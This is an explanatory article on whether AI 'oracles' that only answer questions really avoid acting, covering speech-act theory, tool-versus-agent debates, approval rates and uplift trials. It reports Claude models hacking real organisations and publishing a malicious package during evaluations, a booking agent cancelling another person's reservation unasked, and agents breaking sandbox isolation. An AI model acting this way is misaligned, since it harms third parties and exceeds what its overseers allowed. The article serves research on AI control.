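# When answering a question becomes taking an action, for AI oracles

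## What an AI oracle is, and the claim that it does not act

An AI oracle is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It returns text or a number, and other people or machines determine what happens next. The idea is part of research on how to control AI systems more capable than their makers. A system that cannot move money, send messages or run equipment seems to have few ways of doing harm, even if its goals turn out to be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*.

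Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other kinds of system. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, describes a genie as a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly towards long-range objectives. Narrow oracles are already familiar, and Bostrom gives the calculator as an example. For more general systems, he offers the practical argument that anyone who would feel safe with a genie only if it were confined might do better to deny it access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. Yet Bostrom also holds that each kind of system can more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle and a builder who faithfully follows its blueprints can together do roughly what a genie would do.

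### The exception in the definition

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom discussed the proposal at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) restates their idea of an oracle as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition counts answering a question as acting in the world, and it sets no limit on how large an effect an answer may have.

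Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom add four assumptions. The system runs on a single confined piece of hardware, its operators can reset it, it gets its background information through a read-only module, and it is at least as intelligent as a person. The first three restrict where the computation happens, what the system can carry over between sessions, and how it accesses its sources, but not what happens to an answer after it leaves through the output channel (the screen, file or program interface that carries answers to the outside). In 2012 they therefore concluded only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and that it would still be dangerous.

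Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, writing when large language models were new, drew a distinction for systems that already existed between language agents, which can only produce text, and delegate agents, which take physical actions on a person's behalf. They think restricting a system to text is worthwhile because it makes the system less able to take control of its surroundings. But they call the distinction fuzzy, because somebody could connect the text output to physical machinery, and they dispute the view that text-only systems could do little serious harm. A capable enough system might also persuade its human gatekeepers to give it access to the machinery.

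*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a move from models that turn inputs into fixed outputs to systems that people deliberately design to change their environment. These systems usually rely on a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model, reads its output and may act on it. According to the survey, once a model can modify files, run code or operate a desktop, its false statements can become concrete failures instead of incorrect text. The model inside the scaffold may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window.

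According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models operating as chatbots. A developer who measures how often a model refuses such requests in a chat window may therefore overestimate how often it will refuse them when it has tools.

Designs that avoid agency are back under discussion. *Scientist AI* is the best-known current proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a recent version in which the predictor stays non-agentic and any actions are taken by audited scaffold code or people.

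### Predictors, question-answerers and advisors

The term "oracle" covers systems that do different jobs. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser 2012), which builds on a draft by Daniel Dewey, distinguishes three types. A predictor takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over data that may come later. For example, it might take fifty years of river levels and return the probability of each level next spring. A question-answerer takes data and a question and works out the answer, such as which streets lie below the flood line. An advisor answers questions about what we ought to do, such as whether the town should evacuate tonight.

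These boundaries are hard to maintain in use. A question-answerer becomes an advisor as soon as somebody asks it what the town should do. It can also become one when the question doesn't ask for advice. Suppose an official asks how many people would probably die if the town evacuated at noon, at six, or not at all. Each answer is a prediction, but together they amount to a recommendation for anyone who wants fewer deaths. Whether a system is advising depends on the question and the person asking as well as on the system, and a developer has full control only over the system.

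Muehlhauser's case against oracles is strongest when they give advice. To answer an open question about what people ought to do, a system needs a full account of what people value. Building a safe advisor would then be as hard as building an AI whose goals match human ones, which is the problem the oracle was supposed to avoid. Muehlhauser argues that the oracle proposals under review are either unsafe or at least that hard to build.

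People already check recommendations from imperfect sources before acting on them, and they can do the same with an oracle's answers. An oracle with no goals of its own would have no reason to slip anything past them. A new drug, for example, has to pass its trials whether a person or a machine designed it. Checking works well when a question has a narrow answer and an established test. It works less well when an answer satisfies the question as worded but breaks an assumption nobody wrote down, because the people who write the tests share that assumption. The protection also depends on who does the checking and what they can still see.

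Another objection is that a machine cannot answer hard questions without having goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that a system has to pick the few correct beliefs out of a great many incorrect ones, and that this is already optimisation towards a goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might try to acquire it. The argument establishes that any useful oracle must carry out some process of selection, but not that it selects among states of the world as well as among answers. Because the argument leaves this open, the long dispute over whether a powerful system can remain a tool has continued.

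### Saying, doing and bringing about

The claim that an oracle "only answers" rests on an everyday contrast between talk and action. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin examined that contrast in lectures at Harvard in 1955. He began by trying to separate utterances that state something from those that do something. For example, the right person names a ship by saying "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" as the bottle breaks, and seems to describe nothing in doing so. "The cat is on the mat" seems only to describe where the cat is.

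The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) explains why the separation between stating and doing failed. Statements can misfire as ceremonies do. If France did not exist, someone who said it was hexagonal would fail to state anything. A warning that a bull is about to charge can be criticized as mistaken, just as a statement can, if the bull is standing still. And sentences that begin "I state that" pass every test for doing something, yet they are plainly statements.

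In place of the two kinds of utterance Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, put three layers that a single utterance can have at once. The encyclopedia's example of thin ice shows all three:

- What the speaker says, which Austin calls the locutionary act. A man beside a pond says "The ice is thin", and means it of that ice.
- What the speaker does in saying it, the illocutionary act. He warns a skater.
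- What the speaker brings about by saying it, the perlocutionary act. The skater stays on the bank.

One simple test for telling the second layer from the third is whether a speaker can perform the act just by saying so. Saying "I warn you that the ice is thin" gives a warning, but saying "I convince you that the ice is thin" doesn't by itself convince anyone, because that depends on the hearer. The same warning may keep one skater off the pond and tempt another onto it. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!" to another man. The speaker has urged or ordered a shooting whatever happens next, but he has got the other man to shoot her only if the man does it.

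Under Austin's scheme, the claim that an oracle does not act is false if taken literally. "Asking or answering a question" is the first item on his list of illocutionary acts, so a speaker who answers is doing something. But on this account every serious utterance is an act, even "Good morning", so calling an answer an act does not distinguish dangerous answers from harmless ones. Austin also warns that "doing something" is a very vague expression.

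His remarks on consequences are more useful. If a man shoots a donkey, it may be correct to say that he moved his trigger finger, pulled the trigger, fired a gun or shot the donkey. We partly choose how many of the consequences to include in a description. Similarly, when a system sends a line of text to a trading program, it may be correct to say that it produced some characters, issued an order or sold the bank's bonds. A developer who says that it merely produced text is giving a true description that leaves out the consequences.

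A sentence's wording also doesn't determine which act the speaker performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. A filter that checks only the wording of an oracle's answer has the same problem. "The bonds go on sale at nine" may be a forecast or an instruction, depending on who receives it and what they normally do with such sentences.

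All of this assumes a speaker, and whether a machine can be one is unsettled. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing and those it deals with can sanction it. On their account, language models that have only been pre-trained fail the first requirement. Löhr (2025) concludes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that either chatbots do not really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility than the one they have.

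Whether anybody, strictly speaking, gave an answer matters less for safety than one might expect, because the answer can have its effects either way. Austin remarks that a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not uttered a word in his sense, but someone who hears the noise may still leave the room. The philosophical question becomes important again when something has gone wrong and a court has to determine who said what, and with what intent.

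### Four questions about any answer

If answering is always an act in some minimal sense, it is useful to ask what makes one answer more of an act than another. That depends mostly on four questions.

- Who or what executes the answer? The executor is the person, organisation or program that turns an answer into a change in the world. The skater who hears the warning is one, and so is a script that runs every line it receives.
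- How much does the executor still have to decide? Austin stresses the difference between suggesting, advising and ordering. An answer may leave a reader to weigh several options, or it may leave only a button to press.
- What did the speaker know or intend? People judge a warning differently if the speaker hoped it would tempt the skater onto the ice. With an oracle the question may pass to the company that built it or to the person who asked.
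- Did training, or the system itself, select the answer for its effects? Two otherwise identical sentences differ in an important way if one came out because it was accurate and the other because of what readers would do on seeing it. Some oracle designs address this directly, by having the system choose each answer as if nobody would ever read it or by limiting how much information an answer can carry.

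These questions can have different answers for the same output. A program may automatically execute a line the oracle wrote, even though nobody intended harm and nothing selected the line for its effects. A forecast may leave readers free to decide what to do, even if training that rewarded their reactions shaped its wording. A single scale from "information" to "action" would hide these differences.

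A bank treasurer, the officer responsible for having cash on hand when the bank owes it, provides a case in which all four questions arise. Suppose the treasurer consults an oracle in the course of one morning and makes five requests:

1. A fact: which large deposits fall due this month?
2. A recommendation: should the bank sell bonds or borrow in order to repay them?
3. A step-by-step plan for selling the bonds.
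4. An order to sell them, in the format that the bank's trading system executes.
5. A forecast: how likely is a run on the bank, with many depositors withdrawing their money at once, before the end of the month?

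## Answers that software carries out

In the fourth request, the bank treasurer asks for an order to sell bonds, in the format that the bank's trading system executes. When a program carries out an answer, the answer can change something before anyone has read it. Developers connect models to such programs through tools. A tool is an operation that other software offers, such as reading an email, transferring funds or deleting a file, and a tool call is a model's request to use one.

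### From a line of text to a transaction

Suppose the treasurer types "Raise 20 million by Friday" into a system that consists of a model and a scaffold. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the treasurer's message and a list of tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a description and the details that a request must include. An order tool might need the name of a bond, an amount and the lowest acceptable price.
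2. The model produces text. Some of it may be prose for the treasurer. The rest may be a structured request that names the order tool and fills in the bond, the amount and the price.
3. A parser, which is code that looks for text in this form, finds the request and separates it into its parts.
4. The scaffold passes those parts to the trading system, which sells the bonds.
5. The scaffold adds the result, such as the price the bank received, to the model's input and calls the model again.

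Here, as in a chat window, the model receives text and produces text. The code in the fourth step makes the sale, and it would execute the same request if a person had typed it.

Many applications find and call their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an application can discover new tools while it is running, and that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description match what it does. A person who reads the request may therefore be unable to tell what it will do. The standard also lets developers intervene just before the fourth step with a program that holds each request and then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user.

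If the scaffold instead stops after the second step and displays the text, the same order only describes a trade. The treasurer can copy it into the trading system, change the price or close the window. The model, its input and its output can be identical in both cases.

Even the company that runs a model may not know whether software has carried out the model's answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Claude, its language model. Some of them ordered financial trades, but Anthropic could not determine whether customers' software executed them. A separate question is whether the law would treat such an order as speech. Courts have faced this question over computer code, and Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, consider it more urgent as AI systems "stop talking and start acting".

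### A loop around a question-answerer

A scaffold can also turn a system that only answers questions into one that pursues a goal. The programmer writes a loop that prompts the oracle with "Given this goal and this record of what has happened so far, what should be done next?" The code carries out the answer, adds the result to the record and repeats the question until the oracle answers that nothing is left to do.

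If the goal is to have 20 million in cash by Friday, the first answer may be to look up which deposits fall due, the second to get prices for several bonds, and the third to sell one of them. If the sale fails, the next answer may be to borrow instead. Nobody has retrained the model, and it could have given each of these answers to a treasurer reading a screen. Yet the model and the software together do most of what people mean by acting as an agent, because they keep working towards a goal, adjust when something gets in the way and take individual steps that nobody asked for.

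Some researchers, including those working on Scientist AI, use this separation on purpose. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) treats the boundary of "the AI system" as relative, so the term may cover the model alone or the model together with its scaffold and tools. Evidence that the model alone is safe doesn't settle whether the combination is safe.

The more questions an oracle can answer well, the less reason there is to expect it to fail at "what should be done next?" Still, an oracle can be good at answering questions without being good at choosing actions, and today's agents rely on models that developers trained for this work. This limits how well the loop performs.

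Inside such a loop, even an ordinary question can lead to an action. Lu and Bengio retell an ABC News report about an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked a personal agent running on Claude whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user had not told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not restore the booking. An oracle that only displayed answers on a screen could only have told him that the move was probably possible.

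Sometimes a single setting determines whether an agent needs confirmation before it acts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that help scientists run large computations. Under the "approve" setting, an agent may edit files in the user's own project, but it needs confirmation before it changes files elsewhere or submits a job. Under "autopilot", it does all of this without confirmation. The "approve" setting also requires confirmation for any change to the agent's own configuration, because an unnoticed change could alter what the agent is permitted to do.

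Every language model only outputs text, including one that sells bonds. Whether that text leads to an action depends on what the output is connected to. A developer who relies on a model only outputting text therefore has to know what people have connected to the output channel, and whether the outputs can change that connection.

### Simulations with a live connection

Anthropic got the first of these wrong in several of its own safety tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases, and the company's September assessment adds a fourth. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described a simulation without internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises, the machines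 did have internet access, so commands that everybody regarded as part of an exercise reached real organisations.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

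In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and reran the model from points in the original transcript. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now believes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regrets making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

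The two explanations are compatible. The models' dispositions affected which commands they issued, and the network determined whether those commands affected real systems. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended.

This mistake went unnoticed for months, which matters to anyone who assumes that a system's outputs are inert. The earliest case was in January, and Anthropic began its review only in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either. The prompt described the machines as offline, and nobody had checked the connection well enough to discover otherwise. The false description may also have made the outputs worse, since Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently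 towards real systems if the prompt had disclosed the internet access.

Two other incidents that became public that summer had different causes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took unauthorised actions. Lu and Bengio recount that agents at OpenAI started in an environment that was isolated, but their own outputs broke the isolation by exploiting an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages.

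### Letting a model propose but not execute

If an output may have real effects, a developer can require a decision before software carries it out. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a strict rule about who or what may make that decision.

The rule first applied to figures. A sales manager who asks a language model for last week's sales usually can't read the database query that the model writes, and so can't tell an invented figure from a correct one. In Wu's design, the model interprets the request and asks about missing details, but never produces the figure. Ordinary code then compares the request with a list of questions that the system can answer, and declines if none fits. Before computing anything, the system restates the question in everyday language and waits for the manager to agree. Fixed code then runs the query, and the same question always produces the same query.

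Under Wu's rule for systems that act, a component that can fabricate may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. At the bank, the model could turn "Raise 20 million by Friday" into a proposed sale, shown to the treasurer as something like "Sell 20 million of the bond due in 2031, at a price of at least 98." If the treasurer agreed, fixed code would turn that sentence into exactly one order. If a request matched nothing on the list, the code would refuse it instead of substituting something similar.

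The evidence for this is thin. Wu led work on a question-answering system of this design that ran in production for about two years, but gives no performance figures for it. The version for actions is a hypothesis, and Wu has not built it.

If the treasurer confirms every proposal, a model that chooses the proposals also chooses which orders the bank executes, even though fixed code still carries out each sale. The model still can't use a kind of order that is missing from the list, and the bank always executes the order the treasurer saw. But a ruinous sale would go through if it were of a permitted kind and accurately described. Wu accepts that users may agree carelessly. They may also agree to something they haven't understood, without any visible error, if the restatement isn't in terms they know.

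How much the rule protects in practice therefore depends on how often people stop a bad proposal.

### How often people approve

Confirmation steps are already common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Most of the data on them comes from coding agents, which typically ask a developer before they run a command or change a file.

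Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. But in an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, where one request per session displayed a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

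The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result while announcing an automated check to replace these requests. But Yan, who has no such product to promote, found something similar among 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 12 of the 34 people in this group also let the agent read private messages.

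Another group in Yan's study first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved about two thirds of the excessive actions the system asked them about. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

Surveys suggest that even careful people approve actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% did so. In a smaller survey, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they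 approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

Reviewers seem to approve AI agents' code more readily as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed finished code from AI agents over seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9% of submissions in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. The agents' code may have improved, which the study did not measure directly, but the approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period.

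Many users remove the confirmation step. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so at least some of them were still watching. Watching works for a long task whose steps somebody can undo, but a bond sale may be complete before anyone can interrupt it.

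Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing manual approval with an automated guardrail, a check that can withhold an answer. In the study with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But the guardrail breaks Wu's rule, because a model's fallible judgement now helps determine which actions the scaffold executes. A model that keeps trying could also still get a dangerous command through. If an agent proposed five, and the guardrail had an independent 89% chance of catching each, at least one would get through about 44% of the time.

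People might stop more bad proposals if they could see what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user asked to approve a one-line command that runs a script can't see from the command what the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only the command.

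Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. This fits the explanation, although many who rejected plans may just have wanted a different approach. Yan's results suggest that clarity is not enough, because participants saw every action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and still approved many that nobody had asked for.

A developer who relies on confirmation can at least measure how well it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, and tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. It also recommends that the person who approves an action not benefit from it. At the bank, the developer could occasionally show the treasurer an obviously wrong sale that the trading system would block, and have an officer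 with no stake in the real sales confirm them.

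## Step-by-step plans that people carry out

The bank treasurer's third request is for a step-by-step plan for selling the bonds. The treasurer, rather than a program, carries out this plan. People who follow a plan do the work themselves, so they have more chances to notice a mistake, and more chances to make one, than people who only click to approve an agent's command, often without reading it closely.

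A plan is a set of decisions made in advance. To sell 20 million in bonds, somebody has to decide which bonds to sell, in what order, in what amounts and at what minimum price, and what to do if buyers offer less or a step goes wrong. The more of these decisions the plan includes, the fewer the treasurer has to make. If it includes all of them, the treasurer only has to decide whether to follow it.

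### From a fact to a full plan

The treasurer could ask for answers that settle more and more of the sale:

| The answer | What it settles | What the treasurer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A fact: deposits of 20 million fall due on Friday | How much cash the bank needs, and by when | How to raise it, and everything that follows |
| A recommendation: sell bonds instead of borrowing | How to raise it | Which bonds, how many, at what price and in what order |
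| An outline: sell the bond due in 2031 first, then the one due in 2034 | Which bonds, and the order | Amounts, prices, timing, and what to do if something goes wrong |
| A full plan, with amounts, lowest prices and a fallback for each step | Nearly everything that anyone could foresee | Whether to follow it, and how to handle surprises |

The length of an answer is a poor guide to how many decisions it leaves to the reader. Ten pages on the bond market may leave every decision open, while a one-line answer such as "Sell 20 million of the 2031 bond before noon, at 98 or better" settles most of them.

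Even a full plan leaves the treasurer to handle surprises, unless the treasurer can ask the oracle about those too. Suppose the main buyer pulls out at ten o'clock. The treasurer types this in, gets a new instruction, follows it and reports the next problem. This resembles the loop in which a scaffold repeatedly prompts a model for the next step, except that the treasurer does the job of the code. An oracle can therefore make more of the decisions in a conversation than in a plan written in advance.

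A person can still stop a plan, either by refusing to go on or by failing at one of the steps. An honest treasurer who notices that a plan would ruin the bank will refuse. A dishonest treasurer who has asked how to steal from the bank can't be counted on to refuse, so the bank's protection depends on the treasurer failing at the theft. An experienced treasurer is more likely to spot a ruinous plan, but also more likely to succeed at stealing.

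### The dispute over tools and agents

In 2012, people concerned about AI risk argued over whether a system that proposes plans is much safer than one that carries them out. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it was. He criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for neglecting the possibility. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument.

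Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent executes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky also sees no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone, because it has no overall goal that a trick would serve. It may still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first.

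Karnofsky is right that displaying a plan matters, because it gives the user a chance to reject it. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who reads both will choose the second, but the choice is easy only because one sentence is enough to show what is wrong with the first.

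Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that many useful plans are much harder to judge. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could justify a pawn move only with a search through billions of sequences of moves. A planner also can't examine every possible plan, so the one it returns depends partly on what its search finds easily. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, warn that an oracle whose answers are difficult to verify could carry out an intricate plan through a user who knows nothing about it.

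A later version of the objection is that the plan itself is dangerous. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from 2023, discusses a plan chosen at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a fast simulation of a whole human brain. MIRI thinks that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, because a plan this ambitious is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats. The argument applies whether an agent, a script or a person carries out the plan.

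The argument concerns goals far beyond what people can achieve today, whereas a plan to raise 20 million by Friday requires control over little more than some bonds. It also assumes that AI systems will produce plans that resemble random ones more than human ones. MIRI believes this even of systems trained to imitate people, if they become capable enough. Someone who rejects this premise can still accept that a plan may be dangerous before any AI has the means to execute it. Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing helps with that danger only if the person who reads the plan can recognise the danger.

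Yudkowsky also disputes that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In these cases, getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. The writer Gwern develops this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People who use a route planner want to reach their destination, preferably without driving, and directions are only a means to that. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process.

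Gwern uses the history of chess to show how the human role can shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves the software suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects a similar pattern elsewhere, with users checking a tool less as they come to trust it. He also argues that agents will be better at thinking as well as acting, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn more efficiently than one that can't.

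For a few years, the evidence seemed to go against both sides. A forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, called them both "fairly wrong" because language models were more general than supporters of tools expected, but "extremely non-agentic". Companies have since turned the same kind of model into agents that write code, send messages and place orders, much as Gwern predicted. He acknowledged that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow this down. His argument is about what people will choose to build, so it doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim that a tool would be safer.

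Yudkowsky's reply says that anyone who wants to rely on a planning oracle should understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". Neither side answered this question, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress toward a precise answer. Experiments with people can now provide part of it.

### Uplift and its arithmetic

These experiments try to measure uplift, which is how much an answer improves a person's chance of success:

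uplift = chance of success with the answer − chance of success without it

"Without it" means relying on whatever the person would have used otherwise, such as a search engine, a textbook or a colleague. Detailed instructions for something everybody can already do give no uplift.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a difficult task. With only a search engine, 2% would succeed, and with the oracle's plan, 5% would. The uplift is 3 percentage points, or 30 more successes on average (50 instead of 20). If the plan never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then 30 of the 50 who succeed with it, or 60%, would have failed without it. The other 950 people would fail either way.

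People who report uplift often give a ratio instead, which here is 2.5. A ratio alone doesn't show how much is at stake. If the plan raised the chance of success from 0.02% to 0.05%, the ratio would still be 2.5, but 1,000 attempts would produce only 0.3 additional successes on average. The stakes also depend on the task, since 30 additional successes matter far more if a single success could kill many people than if the task is repairing a bicycle.

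Small effects are difficult to measure. In a trial with ten people in each group and success rates of 2% and 5%, there is about a 49% chance that nobody in either group succeeds. A trial would need nearly 600 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most researchers therefore measure something more common than complete success, such as correct answers, experts' ratings of written plans or the number of steps a person completes.

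### What trials have found

Until recently, developers published few such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders scored the written plans.

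The largest gains appear when a task is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Of the 57 participants, ten from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with the models and without them, while 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds worked under one condition only. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with the models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets where experts had been tested. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

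Yet the models often did better alone than the novices using them. The novices must therefore have lost some of what the models could provide, by asking for the wrong thing, choosing the wrong answer or changing a correct one. This means a model's test score can mislead developers about what its users will achieve, even when users only have to submit an answer.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched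 off. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the central series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better at one task, growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. So the models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped noticeably more of them finish.

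The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing the central series by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of people would finish without AI, this range extends from about 20 fewer successes per 1,000 people to about 90 more. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were far harder than they or the specialists they consulted had expected.

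Several details suggest why the help fell short. The models often recommended incorrect materials, and novices didn't know enough to notice. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the other group to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

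Amazon has since run a much larger trial of written plans, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 527 people with limited scientific training were asked to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model, another used only a search engine, and a third used the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

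The researchers required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the company retested it. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day. Requiring both kinds of plan to improve reduces this problem.

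A good answer doesn't always produce uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for the radiological plans. A developer who looked only at the quality of the answers would have expected similar results for both. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

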